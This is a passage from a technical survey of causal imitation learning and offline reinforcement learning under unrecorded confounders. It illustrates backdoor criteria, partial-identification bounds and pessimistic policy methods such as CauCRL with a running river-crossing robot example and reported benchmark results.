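3. Give the policy the compressed state, the graph and the goal, and average its output over several sampled graphs in place of the sum in the backdoor formula.

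Wang and colleagues report that their method generalised to new goals significantly better than existing methods on several benchmarks, including simulated lifting, wiping and stacking. They prove that the learner can identify the correct graph if it observes every part of the state and every action, and if the dependencies in the data match those the graph implies. A wind that affects both the operator's choice and the next state violates the first assumption. The graph would also be a poor proxy for the wind, since the same variables influence each other on calm and windy days. Some of the method's advantage may come from ignoring irrelevant objects, which would help even without a hidden common cause.

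### Matching an expert who sees more

A designer may only want a policy that performs as well as the person who made the log. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, call an expert's performance *imitable* if the recorded data and the causal graph determine a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes in every causal model consistent with the graph. Performance can be imitable even when the log doesn't record the outcome.

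Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also reacts to. In a simplified version where each variable has two values, the driver always responds correctly, but a policy that perfectly copies the recorded relationship between traffic and acceleration is right only half the time.

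For a single decision, they prove that imitation is possible if and only if some set Z of the policy's inputs blocks every backdoor path from the action to the outcome. They call this the *π-backdoor criterion*. If such a set exists, the imitating policy is P(a | Z), the probability that the expert takes each action given only the inputs in Z. Ordinary cloning is the special case in which the expert and the learner have the same inputs.

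Leaving out the other inputs can be essential. In one test, the log also recorded the braking of a car to the left. That car responded to the same tail light as the driver, and the weather, which was hidden, affected both its braking and the outcome. The braking was therefore a collider, and using it as an input opened a path between action and outcome. The total difference between the policy's outcome probabilities and the expert's was 0.002 when the policy used only the front car's speed, and 0.29 when it also used the braking.

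This theorem does not justify relabelling, because it allows only inputs that the action cannot affect, and the achieved goal is an effect of the action. A commanded goal is allowed because somebody chose it before the agent acted. If the expert nearly always reached the commanded goal, the achieved and commanded goals are almost the same, so relabelling makes little difference and adds little to what the original commands provided.

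Matching an expert and knowing the effects of actions are separate problems, and Zhang and colleagues give examples where each is possible without the other. The river log with weather-station data is another example, because the analyst can compute both routes' success rates but no policy without a wind sensor can match the operator's 85%. When the log omits the outcome, the analyst may be able to guarantee that a policy does as well as the expert without knowing how well the expert does.

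The data sometimes allow imitation even when the graph doesn't guarantee it. If the action affects the outcome only through a recorded variable, a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of that variable also reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on a handwritten-digit image task, where it reduced the difference between the policy and the expert from 0.19 to 0.06.

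### Several decisions

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to sequences. The condition that justifies the g-formula is not enough for imitation. In the paper's counterexample, a hidden coin U₁ determines the expert's first action. A recorded signal then shows whether U₁ differs from a second hidden coin U₂, and the expert's second action copies the signal. The run succeeds if the second action correctly indicates whether the *first action* differs from U₂. The expert always succeeds, but a learner that cannot see U₁ succeeds half the time, whatever it does. The analyst can correctly compute the effect of every fixed plan, but no such plan matches the expert.

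Their *sequential π-backdoor criterion* starts from the last action and works backwards. For each action, the analyst picks a set of earlier recorded variables as its inputs and redraws the graph so that all later actions depend only on the inputs already picked for them. The action passes if it meets either of these tests in the new graph:

1. Its inputs block every backdoor path to the outcome.
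2. It no longer has any effect on the outcome.

If every action passes, a policy that copies the expert's frequencies given those inputs matches the expert. If no choice of inputs makes every action pass, then in some world with the same graph, no imitator can match the expert. Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs, if any exist, without trying every combination. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* includes examples in which this criterion holds and the ordinary sequential criterion fails, and examples of the reverse.

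The second test matters when a later action can make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose the operator hears a forecast at the depot, marks "bridge" or "detour" on the robot's route card, and follows the card at the river. The log omits the forecast but records the wind at the river. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the operator arrives 85% of the time, as before. A learner without the forecast can only mark the card at random. If it then follows that card, it arrives 65% of the time. If it ignores the card and takes the bridge as often as the operator did in the observed wind, it matches the operator's 85%. The card predicts the operator's route perfectly, so a designer who chose inputs by how well they predict the log would wrongly choose the card over the wind.

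Kumor and colleagues tested how much the choice of inputs matters in typical cases by generating 10,000 random models for each of four graphs and comparing the average outcomes of expert and imitator. On a graph where a later action has to compensate for an earlier one, the average gap was 0.04% with the right inputs and about 0.27% with the usual choices. Both gaps are much smaller than the drop from 100% to 50% in the counterexample. "Not imitable" therefore means that imitation isn't guaranteed to match the expert, though a particular policy may still come close.

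The criterion uses only the graph, not the numbers in the log. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) studies what changes for single decisions when the analyst also knows that some causal links are inactive in certain contexts, for example that the wind has no effect on the detour.

### Robots in windy mazes

The exact procedure becomes impractical for tasks with a thousand steps because the set of inputs grows with every step. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) solves the problem for a short window of k steps and reuses the answer throughout the run. The paper proves that this is valid if the causal structure is the same at every step and no influence on a variable, including influence through chains of hidden common causes, reaches back further than the window.

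The experiments use simulated robots in mazes. In some tasks, a four-legged "ant" walks through a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert observes the ant's orientation, while the learner observes only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass is a collider between the wind and the orientation, so the criterion excludes it. In the other tasks, a humanoid robot walks through tremors with a vibration sensor that has the same defect.

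The comparison included cloning and three methods that also practise in the environment. GAIL trains a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's own, and IQ-Learn infers values that would explain the expert's behaviour. Each method ran once with the selected inputs and once with every available input. The success rates were:

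| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Cloning, selected inputs | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| GAIL, selected inputs | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SQIL, selected inputs | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| IQ-Learn, selected inputs | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Best method with all inputs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

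With selected inputs, SQIL reached 91% of the expert's success rate averaged over the four tasks, IQ-Learn 90% and cloning 74%, compared with 6% for cloning with all inputs. Tagor and colleagues explain that the experts' success rates are low because even the experts cannot see the wind or the tremors. The last column is weak evidence, since it rests on 100 runs per learner and an expert that usually failed.

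The gap between selected and unselected inputs appeared only when the wind or tremors in use differed from those in training. Under the training conditions, the methods with all inputs did about as well as the others and sometimes better, because the compass was useful there. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of changed conditions than about the error in the bridge log, which misleads the robot even if the wind pattern never changes. It also means that a designer who tests a policy only under the conditions of the log would miss the problem.

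The ant maze does not meet the full criterion either, because the learner never sees the robot's orientation. The theory explains why the compass should be removed, but the high success rates are an empirical finding. SQIL and IQ-Learn also interacted with the environment for up to two million steps, which a designer with only a stored log cannot do. The relevant results for that designer are those for cloning, whose small errors accumulated as the tasks got longer. In the large ant maze, history windows of 1 to 10 steps worked well, but most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

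All of these graphical methods require the analyst to supply the causal graph, and a missing arrow can invalidate the result. If the analyst of the river log left out the operator's sense of the wind, copying the operator's mix of routes would satisfy the criterion. The analyst would then expect the robot to match the operator's 85% arrival rate, but it would arrive 65% of the time.

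## What can be learned when the common cause was never recorded?

If the log omits the wind and contains no usable proxy for it, no calculation can recover the success rates of the two routes across the river. The log shows how the bridge did on the 500 days when the operator took it, and how the detour did on the other 500. It doesn't show how each route would have done on the days when the operator chose the other one. Different worlds can fill those gaps differently and still produce the same log:

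| World | Bridge on the detour days | Detour on the bridge days | Bridge every day | Detour every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator felt the wind | 10% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| The operator tossed a coin | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Gaps filled in the detour's favour | 0% | 100% | 45% | 90% |
| Gaps filled in the bridge's favour | 100% | 0% | 95% | 40% |

As before, the robot should take the detour in the first world and the bridge in the second, and a larger log would not show which world the robot is in.

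*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if the recorded data are compatible with more than one value of it. The analyst can then compute only the range of those values.

### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski published the basic method in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets it out for two actions and a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst splits the success rate according to what the operator chose:

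P(g | do(bridge)) = P(g | bridge) · P(bridge) + x · P(detour).

Here x is the share of the detour days on which the bridge would have succeeded. The log supplies everything except x, which must lie between 0 and 1:

- Bridge: from 0.9 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.45 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- Detour: from 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.40 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.90.

The true rates of 0.5 and 0.8 lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that the log doesn't show which route is better. The bridge could be anywhere from 45 percentage points worse to 55 points better. More data of the same kind would not narrow the ranges, because the width of each one is the share of runs in which the operator took the other route.

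Without further assumptions, bounds can never show that one action has a strictly higher success rate than another. The lowest possible rate for one action is at most the share of runs that used it, and the highest possible rate for any other action is at least that share, since the other action might have succeeded in all of those runs.

A cautious designer might pick the route with the better worst case, which is the bridge, at 0.45 against 0.40. That choice is wrong if the operator felt the wind. The worst case is the lower bound β(a | s) · P(g | s, a), the same product GCSL uses to rank actions. For a single decision, the greedy GCSL policy therefore already maximises the worst case, and choosing by worst case changes nothing unless the designer adds information from outside the log.

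### Knowing which days the operator chose

Sometimes a designer knows whether the operator tended to choose a route on better or worse days. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes an assumption called *monotone treatment selection*, which holds if the people who chose a treatment would have done at least as well on average as those who did not, whichever treatment both groups had received. In the river example, this means that the days when the operator chose the bridge were on average at least as good for crossing, by either route, as the days when they chose the detour. A designer who knows that operators avoid the bridge in bad weather could defend this assumption without any record of the wind.

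The assumption narrows both ranges:

- The bridge would have succeeded on at most 90% of the detour days, so its overall rate lies between 0.45 and 0.90.
- The detour would have succeeded on at least 80% of the bridge days, so its overall rate lies between 0.80 and 0.90.

The bridge can now be better by at most 10 points, the difference in the log, and the detour is better in the worst case. But the assumption has to run in the right direction. Doctors who give aggressive treatment to severe cases choose it for patients who would do worse under either treatment, so an analyst of their records would have to reverse the inequality.

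### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

Another approach assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden cause can influence the choice of action. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) assume that the ratio of the odds of an action given the hidden information to its odds in the log always lies between 1/Γ and Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the river log, the overall odds of the bridge are even, but the operator's odds are 9 to 1 in calm weather and 1 to 9 in strong wind, so the true Γ is 9.

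The limit on the odds also limits the inverse-probability weight that each record could deserve. The analyst then searches for the permitted weights that make a route look as bad or as good as possible. For the river log, the results are:

| Assumed limit Γ | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 88–92% | 75–83% |
| 2 | 85–93% | 70–85% |
| 4 | 75–94% | 50–88% |
| 9 | 50–94% | 44–89% |
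| No limit | 45–95% | 40–90% |

The bridge's range includes its true rate of 50% only once Γ reaches 9. A designer who assumed any limit on Γ below 2 would conclude that the bridge is definitely better, and the log would contain no evidence to the contrary.

One way to choose a limit is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of each action change. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this, assuming that the hidden cause is about as influential as the recorded ones. That assumption is reasonable for a detailed medical record, but it could fail badly for a robot log that contains only positions and speeds if the operator paid more attention to the weather than to either.

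Kallus and Zhou use the limit Γ to choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over an existing baseline policy. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) writes their measure as the largest weighted average regret that the permitted weights allow. If the robot currently always takes the detour, the method switches to the bridge only if the designer assumes a Γ below 2. If the robot currently always takes the bridge, the method keeps the bridge at every value of Γ, because the bridge might be the better route. If Γ is large enough, the method guarantees that the new policy will be no worse than the old one, apart from sampling error, but not that it will correct a bad baseline.

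Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone replacement therapy, for which observational and trial results conflicted. Observational data from the Women's Health Initiative suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers had to stop the treatment early in the parallel randomised trial because heart disease had become dangerously more common in the treated group. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on partly simulated data based on the observational study and evaluated them on data based on the trial. In this evaluation, policies learned by ordinary methods caused harm, while their method could improve on the baseline for a variety of possible treatment effects.

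### Randomised runs

A trial removes the need to guess how strong the hidden cause is. If the robot takes each route on 50 randomly chosen days, the detour's estimated advantage will typically fall between 12 and 48 points. Without assumptions, the operator's 1,000 runs show only that the advantage is between −55 and +45 points.

The designer can also measure the missing quantity x directly. The operator states which route they would take, and on some of the days they say "detour", the designer sends the robot over the bridge anyway. If two of 20 such runs arrive, x is about 0.1 and the bridge's overall rate is about 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This method uses the log's 500 bridge runs as well as the new ones, but it requires an operator who still has the information they had when making the log.

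Even an imperfect trial can help set the limit on the hidden cause. In a US study of job training, the organisers randomised who was eligible rather than who took the course. Jin and colleagues computed bounds from that randomisation, then chose the smallest limit at which their confounding model's lower bound no longer exceeded the trial's. Similarly, if a trial of the bridge found a 50% success rate, a limit of 2 or 4 would be too low.

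### Bounds for several decisions

Bounds that make no assumptions quickly become too wide to be useful over several decisions. The lowest possible success rate of a fixed plan is the share of logged runs that followed the whole plan and reached the goal. The highest adds the share of runs that departed from the plan. If only 0.5% of runs follow the plan throughout, as in the earlier 50-step example, the range is 99.5 percentage points wide. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) notes that Manski's bounds remain valid for sequences under any hidden confounding, but describe only a plan's average result given the first observation. They ignore later observations, which a goal-conditioned policy would react to.

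Researchers get narrower ranges for a policy's value by making assumptions about how the hidden cause behaves over time. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, consider cases where it mainly affects one of many decisions. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children, their bounds confirmed some conclusions about which policy was better and invalidated others. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) instead allows confounding at every step but assumes that the hidden factors are drawn afresh each time. Kallus and Zhou's *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes ranges for tasks with no fixed end and demonstrates them on a grid.

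### CauCRL

Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to goal-conditioned policies, and their experiments test it most directly. In their *confounded goal-conditioned decision process*, a hidden variable u affects both the demonstrator's action and the next state, and the environment draws a new, independent value of u at each step.

The central quantity is the *counterfactual transition*, T(s, a, a′, s′). This is the probability that the next state would have been s′ if somebody had set the action to a, in a situation where the demonstrator actually chose a′. The log determines T when a and a′ are the same, because the demonstrator then took the action in question. It says nothing about T when they differ. Averaging over the demonstrator's choices gives the probability that a new policy needs:

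P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_a′ T(s, a, a′, s′) · β(a′ | s).

This is Manski's formula applied to each step, and the entries with a ≠ a′ correspond to x. Each way of filling them in gives a possible world. A policy's *goal-reaching occupancy* in a world is its discounted chance of being at the goal. The *worst-case occupancy* is the lowest occupancy among the worlds that match the log, and Huang and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the true occupancy.

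With continuous actions, the demonstrator almost never takes exactly the action under evaluation, so the log alone cannot rule out any outcome for that action. Huang and colleagues therefore assume smoothness, meaning that the distributions of next states are similar when the states, the evaluated actions and the demonstrator's actions are all similar. For example, if the demonstrator steered 10 degrees left, steering 11 degrees left would have led somewhere nearby. The assumption restricts the outcome less as the evaluated action gets further from the demonstrator's. It is also weakest at the edge of a hazard, where a small change of action can turn success into failure.

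Their algorithm, CauCRL, has six steps:

1. Fit a model of how often the demonstrator takes each action in each recorded state.
2. Fit a model of T. Where a and a′ agree, train it on the log. Where they differ, train it towards states that unskilled behaviour reached, subject to the smoothness limit.
3. Start from a recorded state and action and simulate what follows. At each step, draw a demonstrator's action a′ from the first model and the next state from T, then let the current policy choose the next action.
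4. Train a *critic*, a network that scores state–action pairs, to distinguish states reached in these simulations from states in the failure data.
5. Adjust the policy towards actions with high scores, with a cloning term that keeps it close to the recorded actions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

The simulation draws a new a′ even at its first step. If it reused the recorded action, a and a′ would always match at that step, and the simulation would reproduce the confounded log.

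With perfect training, the critic ranks actions by their chance of reaching the goal in the modelled world, and each update improves the policy in that world. Whether the policy also improves in the real world depends on how well the model approximates the worst case. Pushing the unknown entries towards the failure data approximates the worst case well if those data are mostly states from which the goal can't be reached, such as lava.

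### Three mazes

All three tasks offer a short, dangerous route and a long, safe one. The demonstrator sees the danger and waits for it to pass, but the learner can't see it:

- In Windy Corridor, a grid task, a south wind blows on 10% of steps and can push the agent into lava from six positions. The short route takes about 13 steps and the safe one about 39. The demonstrator took the short route in 952 of 1,000 runs and reached the goal in all of them.
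- In PointMaze, the short route crosses three swamp cells. Each is active on 30% of steps, and an active cell traps the agent for good.
- In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross two zones where rocks may fall. Each zone is active in 40% of episodes, for part of the episode. Half of the demonstrations take the safe route.

The average success rates over five training runs were:

| Method | Windy Corridor | PointMaze | AntMaze |
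|---|---|---|---|
| CauCRL | 91.9% | 100% | 81.5% |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 34.7% | 62.9% |
| Goal-conditioned cloning | 58.6% | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 51.3% | 34.7% | 61.6% |
| Hierarchical implicit Q-learning | 51.3% | 17.6% | 40.9% |

Most of the baselines' scores on the first two tasks are close to what an agent would get by taking the short route blindly. The chance of finding all three swamp cells inactive is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and only hierarchical implicit Q-learning did clearly worse, at 17.6%. In Windy Corridor, an agent that faces a 10% risk at each of six positions has a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of getting through, ignoring winds that speed it up or hold it back. CauCRL took the safe route in every test episode on both tasks, so its remaining failures in Windy Corridor did not come from being blown into the lava.

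Contrastive learning is the most informative comparison because it uses the same type of critic and policy as CauCRL, which changes mainly the futures that the critic learns from. The demonstrator's habits probably do not explain the gap in Windy Corridor either, since every method trained equally often on each distinct state and action in the log.

However, these tasks suit pessimism unusually well. The demonstrator in Windy Corridor waits at an exposed position only when moving forward would be fatal, so the worst-case assumption about those moments is true. If demonstrators also waited because they were tired or overcautious, CauCRL would treat their pauses as evidence of danger and might take 39 steps when 13 would have been safe.

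Learning the safe route in Windy Corridor also required information that was not in the log. At the start, the demonstrator chose that route only 5% of the time. Without further assumptions, its worst-case success rate is therefore at most 5%, compared with roughly 0.95 × 51%, or 49%, for the route past the lava. An agent that relied only on these worst-case rates would choose the route past the lava. CauCRL avoids this because its model treats the result of turning as known and leaves only the result of moving forward uncertain. This is reasonable for a simulated grid, but the designer has to know which actions the hidden cause can affect.

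CauCRL also requires data about failures. For Windy Corridor, Huang and colleagues added 1,000 runs by a random policy to model the worst case. In PointMaze, all methods trained on a log that included 1,451 failures, 600 runs by a demonstrator that could not see the swamps, and 1,200 runs collected for coverage. Three of the four baselines still never took the detour, so adding some unconfounded runs to a confounded log does not protect a method that treats all runs alike.

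The AntMaze result is the hardest to interpret. Huang and colleagues overrode the demonstrator's decisions to wait and kept 300 runs in which a rock then hit the robot. Only CauCRL's transition model used these runs. They are direct evidence of what happens when the agent moves and the demonstrator would have waited, which an ordinary log lacks. Since the team discarded forced crossings that succeeded, this evidence is biased towards failure. The hidden danger lasts for many steps in this task, but the theory assumes it is drawn anew at each step. Every CauCRL run beat every contrastive run, but the best single run, at 91.3%, was by implicit Q-learning.

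The paper is a preprint and all of its tests are simulated mazes. It leaves tasks such as handling objects for future work.

### Worst-case Q-learning

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the same lower bound into a deep Q-network, a standard method that learns the value of each action in a video game. For the action that the demonstrator took, their version makes the usual update from the observed reward and next state. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. The value of an action therefore becomes

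β(a | s) · (usual value) + (1 − β(a | s)) · (worst possible value).

The worst-case method was tested on 12 Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner but visible to the demonstrator. In Pong, the learner could not see the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better than they were. The worst-case learner won by an average of 21.0 points, while an ordinary Q-network trained on the same demonstrations lost by an average of 20.8. Averaged over the 12 games, with a random player at 0 and the demonstrator at 1, the worst-case method scored 1.04 and the ordinary Q-network 0.10. The worst-case method beat the demonstrator in seven games.

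Such large differences probably have more than one cause. If the worst possible value is zero, the formula multiplies each action's value by how often the demonstrator took it. This favours the habits of a demonstrator who is very good at the game, and the main comparison includes no policy that only copies the demonstrator. Training time also matters. A Q-network trained on the masked games scored only 0.13 after a million steps, but Li and colleagues report that such networks usually begin to improve after three million. The results show that the bound can work with images and neural networks, but not how much of the improvement comes from correcting confounding.

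### Optimistic bounds for practice

If the agent can practise, an upper bound may be more useful than a lower one. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* computes an optimistic value V(s) for each state from a confounded log, then adds γV(s′) − V(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ during practice. This addition does not change which policies are best, so a poor estimate can slow learning but can't make a bad policy optimal. In the river example, with upper bounds of 0.95 and 0.90, the robot would try the bridge first, then correct its choice after failed crossings.

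The paper's best-known test uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that scores about 3,300 with all its sensors. When the team hid its thigh joint angle, an ordinary learner scored 1,450 and one guided by the optimistic bound scored 2,762. Guidance from values learned without allowing for confounding reduced the score to 1,096. Results varied a lot between training runs, and guidance from the optimistic bound made no difference when the team hid the torso angle and all the joint angles (305 against 304).

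A network with memory did even better in some of the simpler tasks. When a simulated cheetah could not sense the angle of its front tip, the network with memory scored 7,957, while the optimistic bound left the score at about 2,050. The network could presumably work out the missing angle from earlier observations. On more complex robots, it usually did much worse than the other methods. These results required up to three million steps of practice, so a designer who has only a log cannot use these methods.

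### Combining logs from different settings

Combining several logs may provide information that no single log contains. Suppose the operator's log doesn't record the wind, but a team at a similar river recorded it on every run. If wind affects the routes in the same way on both rivers, the designer can take the routes' success rates in each kind of weather from the second river and weight them by how often the wind blows on the first. Researchers in causal inference call this *transport*.

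*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* extends transport to cases where the hidden cause is missing from every log. It draws on proxies and two related kinds of variable:

- An *instrument* influences the action but not the outcome, except through the action, and is unrelated to the hidden cause. A randomly assigned daily suggestion to use the bridge would qualify if the operator sometimes followed it.
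- A *negative control* shares the hidden cause but has no causal link with the action or the outcome that it serves to check. How many boats stay in harbour on a windy day is an example, since the robot's route can't affect it.

The method uses equations that link these variables across the logs to express the effect of each action in the new setting. It then chooses a policy that does well under every solution that remains plausible given the finite data. This pessimism guards against sampling error. For simple linear models with one decision, the bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records, whereas Manski's range would never shrink in this way. But the designer must know which relationships are the same in every setting, and the instruments or proxies must carry enough information about the hidden cause. Although the paper includes numerical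 experiments that support the theory, the designer cannot confirm most of these assumptions from a log.

### The price of pessimism

A worst-case policy can reject the best action. Suppose the designer assumes monotone selection, so the robot takes the detour. The detour scores 30 points more than the bridge if the operator felt the wind, but 10 points less if the operator tossed a coin. A designer who thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the operator was reacting to the wind should choose the detour, since 0.25 × 30 equals 0.75 × 10. A pure worst-case rule ignores this probability, so it gives an unlikely disaster as much weight as a likely one.

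Minimising the largest possible regret is less one-sided. With Manski's ranges for the river, the robot would take the bridge 55% of the time under this rule, because the bridge might be better by 55 points or worse by 45. This limits the regret in any possible world to about 25 points, but the robot would arrive only 63.5% of the time if the operator had felt the wind. Kallus and Zhou call Manski's version of this approach highly conservative.

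Bounds that are looser than necessary make a robust method too pessimistic. Jin and colleagues criticise Kallus and Zhou's method for this and derive the exact worst case under the same kind of limit on confounding. In their study of job training, a method that ignored confounding recommended training almost everyone. As they allowed for stronger confounding, their own method recommended it for narrower groups, with more education but lower previous earnings. In data from Head Start, a US preschool programme, the ordinary method enrolled no children, while theirs gave priority to children from poorer families whose mothers had less education, so robust policies do not always intervene less. Neither application shows which policy would have worked better, because nobody ran the two side by side.

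When the range of possible effects is too wide to support a decision, Jin and colleagues also consider letting people choose for themselves, since their choices may reflect information the analyst lacks. If the operator is still available at the river, the designer can let them pick the route each day and keep their 85% arrival rate, which no policy without a wind sensor can match.
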